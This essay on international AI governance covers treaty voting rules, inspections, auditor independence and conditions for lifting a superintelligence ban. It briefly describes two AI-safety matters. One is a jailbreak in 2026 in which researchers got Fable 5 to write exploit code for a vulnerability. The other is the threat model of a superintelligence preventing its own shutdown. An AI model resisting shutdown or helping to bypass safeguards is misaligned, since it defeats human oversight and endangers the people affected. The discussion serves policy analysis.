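The council's only members are the United States and China. MIRI describes it as a possible neutral arbitrator, which it could be in a dispute between, say, France and Japan, but not in one between its own members. Suppose China gives notice that satellite images suggest the United States is secretly training a model at a military data centre. The United States acknowledges the notice and explains within five days that the site runs weather forecasts. China then asks for an inspection, which the United States can refuse because inspections require consensus on the council. The United States can apparently also block a finding that it broke the treaty, because the draft requires consensus for all "proactive"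 council decisions. The draft's rules on voting, inspections and disputes don't require an accused member to step aside.

The veto also covers the technical body's decisions. If that body ordered a pause in a declared American run after seeing alarming behaviour, the United States could apparently overturn the order. The draft's safeguard is therefore much stronger before a run starts, when the Chinese inspector can block it, than afterwards.

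China would still have some recourse. The technical body must give both governments everything it learns, and Article XII lets any party act on "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence without first winning a council vote. The council reviews such an action afterwards, but China could use its vote to block a finding that it had overreacted, so each government would in effect judge its own case in the most dangerous dispute the treaty could face.

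Scher and colleagues would probably accept much of this description. They write that no agreement can stop a state from taking whatever protective action it thinks its security requires, and the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow also left each side to judge the other's compliance. The United States and China might never sign a treaty that let other countries find them in violation. But unlike the MIRI draft, the nuclear treaties gave each side a fixed number of inspections that the other had no right to vote down.

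Excluding the accused member from a vote wouldn't work in a council of two, because the accuser would decide alone. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but the Security Council has 15 members and has rarely applied the rule.

Negotiators could instead let inspections go ahead automatically on request, while still requiring both governments to agree to any finding of violation. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, which would limit harassment, and it lets the inspected state approve the inspectors. That right of approval would also need a limit, because a state that could reject every inspector could still block the inspection. The United States could still refuse to admit a violation, but only after inspectors had seen the data centre.

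### What happens when nobody agrees

The chemical weapons treaty already works roughly this way. Under Article IX of the convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The executive council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Three-quarters of all the council's members, or 31 of 41, must vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, an accused council member could block an inspection alone.

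The host can still protect its secrets by negotiating which parts of a site the inspectors see, and it has up to 108 hours after they reach the country to let them inside the agreed perimeter. This delay may not matter much at a chemical plant, where tanks and pipes can hold traces for weeks. But an operator could delete a data centre's logs in minutes, so AI inspectors would need copies of the records stored elsewhere before any dispute began. After an inspection, the council reviews the report and considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If it did, the accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

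No member had used this right by 2025, almost three decades after the convention took effect. A state that demands an inspection risks facing one in return, and it may be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. An automatic right is therefore not enough to make inspections happen. Regular inspections that involve no accusation would probably provide more of the checking, with the right of challenge kept in reserve.

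At the International Atomic Energy Agency, governments that want to act must win a vote of the board of governors, which decides most matters by a simple majority of those voting. The agency's statute requires the board to report any non-compliance it finds to the UN Security Council. In September 2005 the board found, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions, that Iran had failed to comply with its nuclear obligations, but it postponed the report. On 4 February 2006 it voted to report Iran, by 27 votes to three with five abstentions. Russia and China, which had abstained in September, supported the report. Iran had no seat on the board.

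Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against the report, and under a consensus rule any one of them could have stopped it. But a majority was slow to form. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz had become public in August 2002, three and a half years before the vote. The major powers had also agreed that the Security Council would wait until at least March before acting. The council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, after Iran had announced that it had enriched uranium. The default favoured Iran, because nothing happened to it until enough governments agreed.

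When European Union governments are divided over whether to authorise a genetically modified food or feed, the European Commission can decide alone. The European Food Safety Authority first assesses the crop, and the Commission drafts a decision. A committee of member states can adopt or reject the draft by a qualified majority, which now means at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the population. Often there is no qualified majority either way, partly because an abstention counts for neither side. The Commission can then go to an appeal committee. If that committee also reaches no qualified majority, the Commission may adopt the draft, and it usually has.

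This keeps applications moving, but it lets governments avoid responsibility for unpopular approvals. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed letting farmers grow one variety of genetically modified maize and only five supported it. Votes were weighted by country, and the 19 did not have enough to reject it. Shortly before he became president of the Commission that year, Jean-Claude Juncker objected that the rules forced it to authorise modified crops for import even when a clear majority was opposed. Since 2015 a state has been able to ban the cultivation of an approved crop on its own territory, which has made disagreement easier to tolerate. A similar exception would not help once an AI model's weights had been published.

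| Procedure | Votes required | Result of an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, MIRI draft | Both council members to allow it | No inspection |
| Challenge inspection, chemical weapons | Three-quarters of the council to stop it | The inspection goes ahead |
| Report to the Security Council, IAEA | Majority of governors voting | No report |
| Approval of a modified crop, EU | Qualified majority to adopt or reject | The Commission decides |

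The default also affects how governments bargain, because whoever benefits from it can wait. If a pause in training lasts until the council agrees to lift it, a rival government can prolong it indefinitely. If the pause lapses unless the council renews it, the developer's government can wait for it to expire. A treaty might have the pause last until independent testers report, by a fixed deadline, and then lapse unless a majority of the council, excluding those two governments, votes to renew it. This would need a council with more members than the one in the MIRI draft. The treaty would also need an exception for cases where the developer had withheld evidence, since a developer could otherwise end a pause by obstructing the testers.

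For inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention's default seems clearly better than the MIRI draft's, because a needless inspection only takes a few days and perhaps reveals some secrets, while blocking an inspection could hide a training run that the treaty exists to prevent.

### Four disputes and their remedies

A vote settles what the body does, but the losing side may still think the decision is wrong. The useful next steps depend on who disagrees with whom.

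Experts may disagree about what the evidence means. METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol came from one set of attempts and differed only in how the evaluators scored cheating. Agreeing on a scoring rule before the test would resolve that kind of dispute, but adding more votes would not. If the experts disagree about the model's abilities instead, a second panel can help. When two judges of equal skill split, their votes cancel out, and the odds that the model is unsafe return to what they were before either voted. A further independent vote would shift those odds fourfold. The second panel would have to run its own tests, however, or it would risk repeating the first panel's errors. In the meantime, the body could give conditional approval for training up to the next checkpoint. The losing experts should also be able to publish a dissent, so that the council knows where the evidence is weak.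 Courts and political leaders can do little here beyond checking that the experts followed the procedure.

A council of governments can properly overrule the experts by accepting a 0.3 per cent risk because it values the model's benefits. If it instead claims that the risk is 0.03 per cent, it is doing the experts' job, and a second panel should check the number. EU law on genetically modified crops requires the Commission to explain any difference between its draft decision and the food authority's opinion. A treaty could require the council to do the same and to publish the opinion with its explanation, which would help show whether it disputes the experts' estimate or accepts the risk. If the council wanted to approve a model that the experts considered dangerous, it could also attach conditions, such as limiting the model to a smaller group of users. Some disagreements about acceptable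 risk would still have to go to national leaders, because no scientific panel can settle them.

Disputes between states can go to arbitration or to an international court, but both usually require the states' consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets parties take a dispute to the International Court of Justice by mutual agreement. These procedures are also slow. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The WTO panel reported in September 2006 and found that the EU had caused undue delay. In those three years, a developer could train and replace several generations of models. Leaders can act faster, but they might trade a safety finding for a concession on tariffs or chips. Arbitration seems better suited to questions that can wait, such as who pays for a mistaken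 halt, while a neutral technical panel could handle urgent factual questions.

A developer that disagrees with the deciding body needs a different route, because most treaties apply only to governments. Under Article XI only a party can raise a concern, so if inspectors refused a company's run, the company would have to persuade its own government to complain. It might also be unable to challenge the decision in national courts, because international organisations usually have immunity there. The treaty could instead create an appeals tribunal, with technical advisers, that could order a retest or send a decision back for better reasons. The tribunal could also hear complaints that the body had failed to decide. In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on a company's application to grow modified maize, first submitted in 2001.

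If an appeal comes before training starts, the training run can stay on hold while the tribunal considers it. Appeals are harder to handle when people already use the model, because either shutting it off or leaving it on could do damage before the tribunal rules.

### The suspension of June 2026

The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a dispute of this last kind, in which the government made the accusation, judged it and decided when the halt would end. Anthropic released the models on 9 June and received an order on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards.

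The evidence came from Amazon, a competitor that was also a business partner. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found the technique and that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

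Anthropic did not deny that this had happened, but disputed whether it mattered. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted the order lifted. The government emphasised the company's conduct. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported a senior official's view that Anthropic had handled the vulnerabilities recklessly and damaged the government's trust.

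Outsiders could not settle the question because the letter was not public. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, wrote three days after the order that almost everything known about it was secondhand. At least one security researcher who had seen Amazon's work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak", which usually means a trick that defeats a model's safeguards. A separate single-source report suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised that concern with the company.

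There is a serious case for acting before resolving such doubts. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice and that officials can judge the technical merits later. The arithmetic of temporary halts partly supports this. Under the assumptions of the earlier 45-day example, an 18-day halt loses about 2.5 per cent of a model's benefits, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds about 0.0025 per cent.

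But that calculation assumes the halt would prevent the loss. If an attacker could get the same help from a dozen other models, switching off Fable 5 would prevent almost nothing, however serious the vulnerability was. So the most useful question for a reviewer was whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. That question was narrow enough that a competent panel could probably have answered it within days. The UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups could have formed such a panel, since Anthropic says they had tested the model's safeguards before its release.

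Legal review moved much more slowly than the dispute. The order rested partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet it covered foreign nationals everywhere, which the Harvard Law Review called odd. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, added that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Anthropic complied and negotiated, while a customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the order a week later.

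In a separate case, the full ruling came almost six months after the government acted. In late February and early March, the administration declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the designation on 27 August. By then the court had received the government's justification, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that record as "slim". The judge could examine evidence that the government would have preferred not to defend, which is a strong argument for court review. But if a developer had to wait six months for a ruling on a halt, its model might be obsolete by the time it won.

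Fable 5 returned under something close to conditional approval. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the suspension imposed it anyway, with less process than the voluntary scheme the president had just announced.

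The new filter may have closed a dangerous gap, or it may have been a condition for ending a mistaken halt, so its addition does not establish who was right in June. Anthropic says government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. This favours the second explanation, but the testers' own report would be better evidence than the company's summary of it.

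An international body could keep the power to halt a model first and review the decision afterwards. It could give the developer its evidence in writing within a day, ask an institute from another country to repeat the tests, and let the halt expire on a fixed date unless the results justified renewing it. Sharing evidence from confidential sources would be harder, since a government might not want to reveal how it learned that a foreign group had access to a model. Testers could still check what the model can do without knowing the source.

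They would also need a standard to check it against. Anthropic acknowledges that governments have no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same. A treaty would have to set the score at which a halt becomes lawful, and it should not leave that choice to the developers drafting the scale.

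## Keeping the deciding body independent and accountable

A developer that has no say over the standard can still influence a decision if it pays the evaluators, limits their time or might hire them later. Governments can pressure inspectors too. A body strong enough to resist both would itself hold great power, so someone would have to oversee it.

### Public testers and the governments that fund them

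A public institute does not need developers' money, but its government may give it very little. The main US tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, gives $15 million for the US center and nearly $90 million for the British one, a ratio of about one to six.

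At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the 100,000 chips in the example training run cost $4.8 million a day. CAISSI's whole budget would rent them for two or three days, depending on which American figure is used, and the British budget would rent them for about two and a half weeks. According to Lee and Hedlin, American developers released 59 notable models last year, so CAISSI could spend at most about $250,000 on each, even if it did nothing else. An institute this small has to rely heavily on tests that developers run themselves.

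More money would not protect the centre from the government that funds it. In April, the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he took the job. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor left after a few months. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House, and Associated Press later reported that officials had asked the centre to answer informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and funding, while critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

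A treaty body would face similar pressure from several governments. Under the MIRI draft, the council's members pay the regular budget and decide how to divide the cost, so at first all the money would come from the United States and China. The Director-General serves a four-year term that can be renewed once, and can be recalled by the council. Since the council acts by consensus, neither government alone could dismiss a Director-General, but either could block a second term. A single, longer term would remove that reason to please both governments.

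Formal protection may also fail when a major funder wants an official removed. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, campaigned to remove its Director-General, José Bustani. Washington accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani blamed his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Members had re-elected him unanimously two years earlier, but they dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but he had already been replaced. An AI treaty could require a tribunal to find misconduct before any dismissal, and require members to pay several years' contributions in advance.

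### Who chooses the auditors

American policy in 2026 relied more on private auditors than on CAISSI. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. Under the accord, each developer should monitor its own models, have an internal team check those controls, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, while a board committee oversees the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document names no auditors, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

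California's AB 1405 provides for a public registry of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Both let the company being audited choose its auditor, which Lee and Hedlin would no longer allow.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Remaining conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer | Not specified; presumably the developer | The developer can narrow the audit or replace a critical auditor |
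| California's AB 1405 | The company, from registered auditors | The company | The company can pick the most lenient auditor on the register |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, which must have an audit | The developer | Auditors compete for clients that may want an easy pass |
| Lee and Hedlin's proposal | An industry body or a government agency | The same body or agency | An industry body may favour developers, and an agency may favour its government |

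Simply making audits mandatory can worsen the conflict. A developer that volunteers for an audit usually wants one that outsiders will believe, but one that needs a certificate may want the cheapest available. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) warns that firms that do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those that don't. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, objects that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but her objection is sound. An auditor could help design a developer's controls and then approve them, or examine so little that its narrow finding is mistaken by customers for a general endorsement.

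NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a possible conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company, although Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other firms. Accounting firms have faced similar conflicts. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing its accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

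An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on a developer. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Developers also control the timetable. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power, and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

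There is good evidence that auditors' reports depend on who hires them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment there, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. A treaty body could copy this arrangement by assigning evaluators itself and charging developers a fee that does not depend on the outcome.

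Random assignment would be harder for AI, because only a few dozen organisations do this work and some tests need rare skills. METR has shared a building with staff from AI companies, and some of its people have close friends or relatives at those companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. The body could make evaluators disclose these ties and keep them off cases that involve former employers. It could also pay them for a year after they leave, in return for a promise not to join a developer.

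An evaluator with no ties to industry could still look partisan to some governments. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump officials had distrusted many safety evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Recruiting from universities, public agencies and several countries would help, though candidates would still need to know how to test a frontier model.

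### Inspectors and their own governments

The American and Chinese inspectors in the MIRI draft both work for governments with a stake in the result. Requiring both signatures guards against an inspector who favours a home company, but the two governments could agree to have their inspectors pass each other's doubtful runs. Both governments would gain, while other countries would share the risk.

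Adding an inspector from a third country would make such a deal harder to hide. The treaty could require that this inspector be drawn by lot from a list, because parties who must agree on an inspector may favour people who never find anything. The draft's challenge inspections have this weakness, since both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors.

Mixed teams also need enough qualified people from each side. Lee and Hedlin write that China has no central testing body comparable to CAISSI. Many of its best technical experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models. China might therefore have to borrow inspectors from its developers or security services, which would defeat part of the purpose.

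Rotating inspectors between sites stops them growing close to one developer, but it also removes people who have learned how its systems work. Fixed terms protect an inspector from dismissal mid-case, but they do less for an official on loan from a ministry, who will soon return there and depend on it for promotion. Permanent employees of the body have less to fear from their home governments. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, and an AI treaty could include the same rule. A government could still threaten an inspector's family or pension.

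Blind review would hide the developer's name and country from the people who judge the evidence. It suits test scores and edited transcripts, but not on-site inspections, because inspectors know whose data centre they are visiting. A model's outputs may also reveal its developer through their style or by including the model's name. The body could still check for favouritism by relabelling old files with a different country, sending them to a new panel, and comparing its verdicts with the original ones.

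A treaty should probably conceal the applicant's identity from the reviewers where it can, and record how each reviewer voted. Hiding who cast each vote may not reduce bias. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, figure skating's governing body concealed which judge had given which mark, hoping to make deals between judges harder to enforce. The economist Eric Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the change, perhaps because outsiders could no longer see who was biased.

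### What the body may keep secret

Article XIII of the MIRI draft sets the confidentiality rules for the technical body's tests of supervised models. The body's own officials run these tests at its facilities or at monitored data centres. The body may tell member states' officials which tests it ran and summarise the results. States get no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. MIRI describes the details as "secret by default", but the Director-General can release them to governments or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

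This caution is reasonable because a detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone else do the same, and developers would resist testing if the results revealed their methods. Scher and colleagues add that the IAEA has published detailed reports on nuclear programmes despite a confidentiality rule in its statute.

But the secrecy is uneven, because Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. This may conflict with Article XIII's rule on access to models, since the body may hold copies of them. On the most natural reading, the two governments would see every test result, while other countries would see whatever summary the body chose to provide. The condition for wider release is also very hard to meet. A model that could shut down a country's hospitals might not threaten extinction,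 so the Director-General might have no power to send that country the details.

Published reasons with restricted annexes would give outsiders more to judge. The European Commission does something similar in competition cases, where it publishes its decisions with business secrets removed. An AI body could divide the record in this way:

| Material | Who sees it at first | Later release |
|---|---|---|
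| The outcome, the standard, the reasons, any dissent and what the tests left out | Everyone | Not needed |
| Detailed results and the evidence for each part of the safety case | Cleared officials from every member state | To the public after a few years, unless still dangerous |
| Code, training data and instructions for causing harm | The body's staff and an independent reviewer | Only in exceptional cases |

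The independent reviewer would have full access and report publicly on whether the published reasons fairly reflected the evidence. Without this check, the body could use vague language to hide a weak decision. Even carefully worded reasons reveal some information. If the body refused a model because of its hacking ability, for example, foreign spies would learn which model to steal. The body might therefore sometimes have to delay an explanation until the developer had secured the model's weights.

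A body that doesn't publish its findings is hard to assess, as the American experience shows. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISSI kept testing models, but outsiders could no longer check whether political pressure was affecting its findings. Congress began asking about the halt in publication in August.

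Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government also kept its rules for frontier models private, which angered smaller developers. Secret rules are much harder to defend than secret evidence, because an applicant cannot prepare for a standard it has never seen, and nobody else can tell whether officials apply it equally. The body would still need to keep the exact test questions secret so that developers could not train models to pass them.

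### The power to stop everyone

Even an honest and open body would decide who may build the most capable AI, and some people object to anyone holding that power.

Part of the objection is that large companies can afford lawyers and secure data centres and can wait for months, while start-ups often cannot. Large companies also help to write the rules, since those participating in the Accord will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The MIRI draft would also favour incumbents, which could keep running models trained above 10^24 FLOP before the treaty, while newcomers could not train models that large. Incumbents could not improve their models much either, but they would keep their customers.

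The political danger is greater. To enforce the limits, governments would register every large group of chips, monitor what it computes and keep track of researchers who know how to train models. A repressive government would find those records useful. The draft also lets an inspector withhold approval or require changes but doesn't list the permitted grounds, so a government could block a model because of opinions in its output and call the refusal a safety measure. If the two council members colluded, they could appoint a Director-General who exempted their own projects. They would then control the only frontier AI still advancing.

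A country that thought the council had abused the treaty could not easily leave. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Other states could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues accept that someone could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and few ways to prevent permanent dictatorship. A treaty that stops anyone from building it gives the world time to set up better institutions. They note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and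 restricts some nuclear research. Shared control between countries, narrow powers and transparency could limit the new risks.

This reply is most persuasive to people who expect someone to build a controllable superintelligence soon. MIRI doubts that anyone could control one, so its main argument for the treaty is survival. The reply also compares the treaty only with the present race. National licensing or competition law might restrain the companies without giving two governments a veto over every large training run. And pointing to existing surveillance does little to reassure people who already think governments have too much of it.

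The proposed safeguards also need more detail. A treaty could list the only grounds on which the body may refuse a run, and forbid it to order changes unrelated to those grounds. It could apply the same limits to the council members' military projects, with inspectors from other countries present. These rules would make abuse easier to identify, but they would not stop two determined governments that controlled both the council and most of the chips.

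Whistleblowers might expose such abuse. Article X protects people who report violations, cancels confidentiality contracts that would silence them, and offers them asylum. But they would report to the technical body or to a member government, and the council would handle retaliation against them. Someone who found that the body was helping both council members cheat would need an independent court or reviewer.

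### States without a vote

Under the MIRI draft, a country outside the council can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The council may also invite it to join a debate and show it the secret information it needs to take part. But the council does not have to adopt its suggestions, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree. Such a country could therefore have to choose between obeying a rule it never accepted and leaving the treaty and losing its chips.

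The main argument for a small council is speed. Scher and colleagues argue that limiting the number of parties needed to change the agreement makes it as flexible and responsive as possible. Each additional government with a veto can delay the response to a sudden advance, and sharing secret test results with more governments also makes leaks more likely.

The two founders would not bear most of the risk, however, because only about 21 per cent of the world's people live in the United States or China. If harm fell evenly on everyone and the council counted only harm to the founders' citizens, the home state's limit in the earlier decision rule would rise from about 1 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. Giving other countries votes would bring the harm to their citizens into the decision.

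The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* makes a related complaint about the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed in September. It argues that talks on strategic stability could turn into an attempt to set rules for everyone, while other countries cannot check what the two powers agree. Regroup Playbook argues that the UN's universal membership and its legitimacy in poorer countries are advantages over rival blocs. Including more states is also practical because a government with a voice has more reason to report suspicious data centres on its territory.

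A body with broad membership would not always be more cautious. India has argued that AI governance must not make the gap between leading countries and the rest permanent, and countries trying to catch up might vote for looser limits. The Tribune also argues that competition between Washington and Beijing may limit collusion and give countries like India some leverage. It urges India to use that leverage now, while the definitions of an "incident" and a "capability threshold" are still undecided.

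The two designs could be combined. A small council could pause a run or tighten a limit within hours, while loosening a limit or amending the treaty would need the consent of a wider assembly. This would prevent outside countries from delaying an emergency halt and the founders from relaxing the rules for their own benefit. Washington and Beijing would probably resist giving that much power to countries without frontier developers. They might be more willing to share it with a few states that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and the MIRI draft allows for council members with that kind of leverage.

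Taiwan would be the hardest case, because a treaty would need inspectors in its chip factories. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, just as it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan would then have no vote and none of the rights of a party, while China would have a seat on the council. A wider assembly would not solve this, because China would almost certainly oppose giving Taiwan a seat there too.

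## Deciding when a ban should end

Some treaties would ban the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely, so someone would eventually have to decide whether that time had come. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments could decide this between themselves.

Wrongly ending the ban would be much harder to correct than wrongly approving an ordinary training run, which inspectors can usually stop. Regulators in other countries could ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the US regulator misjudged the plane's safety, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the first one with dangerous aims might prevent anyone from switching it off. The mistake would also affect people in every country, including those whose governments had wanted to keep the ban.

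AI researchers would also have no earlier superintelligence to learn from. In 1954 the United States tested a new type of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and its scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. The bomb produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing. They made this mistake even though they had earlier bombs and well-tested physics to work from. AI researchers would have to use much weaker theory to predict the behaviour of a system more capable than any they had studied.

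### The proposed conditions

The shortest list of conditions is in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until two conditions hold. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the decision to go ahead must have "strong public buy-in". The statement does not commit them to ending the ban once both conditions are met. It also does not define "broad" or "strong", which probably made it easier for people with different views to sign.

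Scher and colleagues suggest a longer list of conditions for the MIRI draft, though they leave the details open. Alignment researchers might need a years-long record of solving problems in their field, and an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The world might also need strong controls on misuse and the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored project to build the system cautiously. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. If a monitored project is one of the conditions, "lifting the ban" might mean letting a single laboratory go further while everyone else stays under the old limits.

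Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with no permanent ban. Their network of safety institutes could pause development above a computing threshold if the risks were unacceptable, so a pause would presumably end once auditors judged the risks acceptable. They also describe a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others to prohibit development above a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Tying a halt to risk avoids one enormous decision about superintelligence in general, but it requires the institutes to measure the risk, and MIRI thinks nobody can do that.

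The Future of Life Institute has since made more immediate demands. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He also called for licences that require developers to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are controllable and safe. He did not specify what would end the halt.

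### Whose agreement counts

Whether a scientific consensus exists depends on who counts as a scientist. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Suppose all 5,000 attend, and 90 per cent of them think superintelligence would be safe, but only 40 per cent of the other 65,000 attendees agree. Then about 44 per cent of all attendees would think it safe.

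Company researchers know frontier models best, but many own shares that would rise in value if the ban ended. A treaty could require separate polls of researchers inside and outside the companies, and require both groups to agree before the ban ends. It could also limit specialists to questions about their own subjects. Alignment researchers can judge whether a training method works, and security engineers can judge whether a spy could steal the weights, but neither group has special authority on unemployment.

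Surveys of expert opinion can also mislead when many people do not respond. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, so the true share could be quite different, but it would have to be far lower to support a claim of broad consensus on safety.

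Even a very large majority of experts might not be enough to justify ending a ban. Suppose 95 per cent of experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent, and the other 5 per cent put it at 10 per cent. If the deciding body has no reason to trust one expert more than another and weights their estimates equally, the average is about 0.5 per cent. That is 50 times the majority's estimate and five times the 0.1 per cent limit used in earlier examples.

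Counting dissent this way would let a few people maintain the ban by naming a high enough number. The body could instead ask dissenters to describe how the system might fail and what test result would change their minds. Independent researchers would then run the test. An objection that survived the test would count against lifting the ban even if few experts held it. But this procedure cannot settle an objection that could be tested only on a real superintelligence, and MIRI's main objection is close to that.

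### What the UN's scientific panel can do

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). In its preliminary report (July 2026), the panel describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. It documents where scientists agree and disagree, and its work should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". If researchers agreed on a way to align superintelligence, the panel could therefore report that, but telling governments to lift a ban would probably exceed its mandate.

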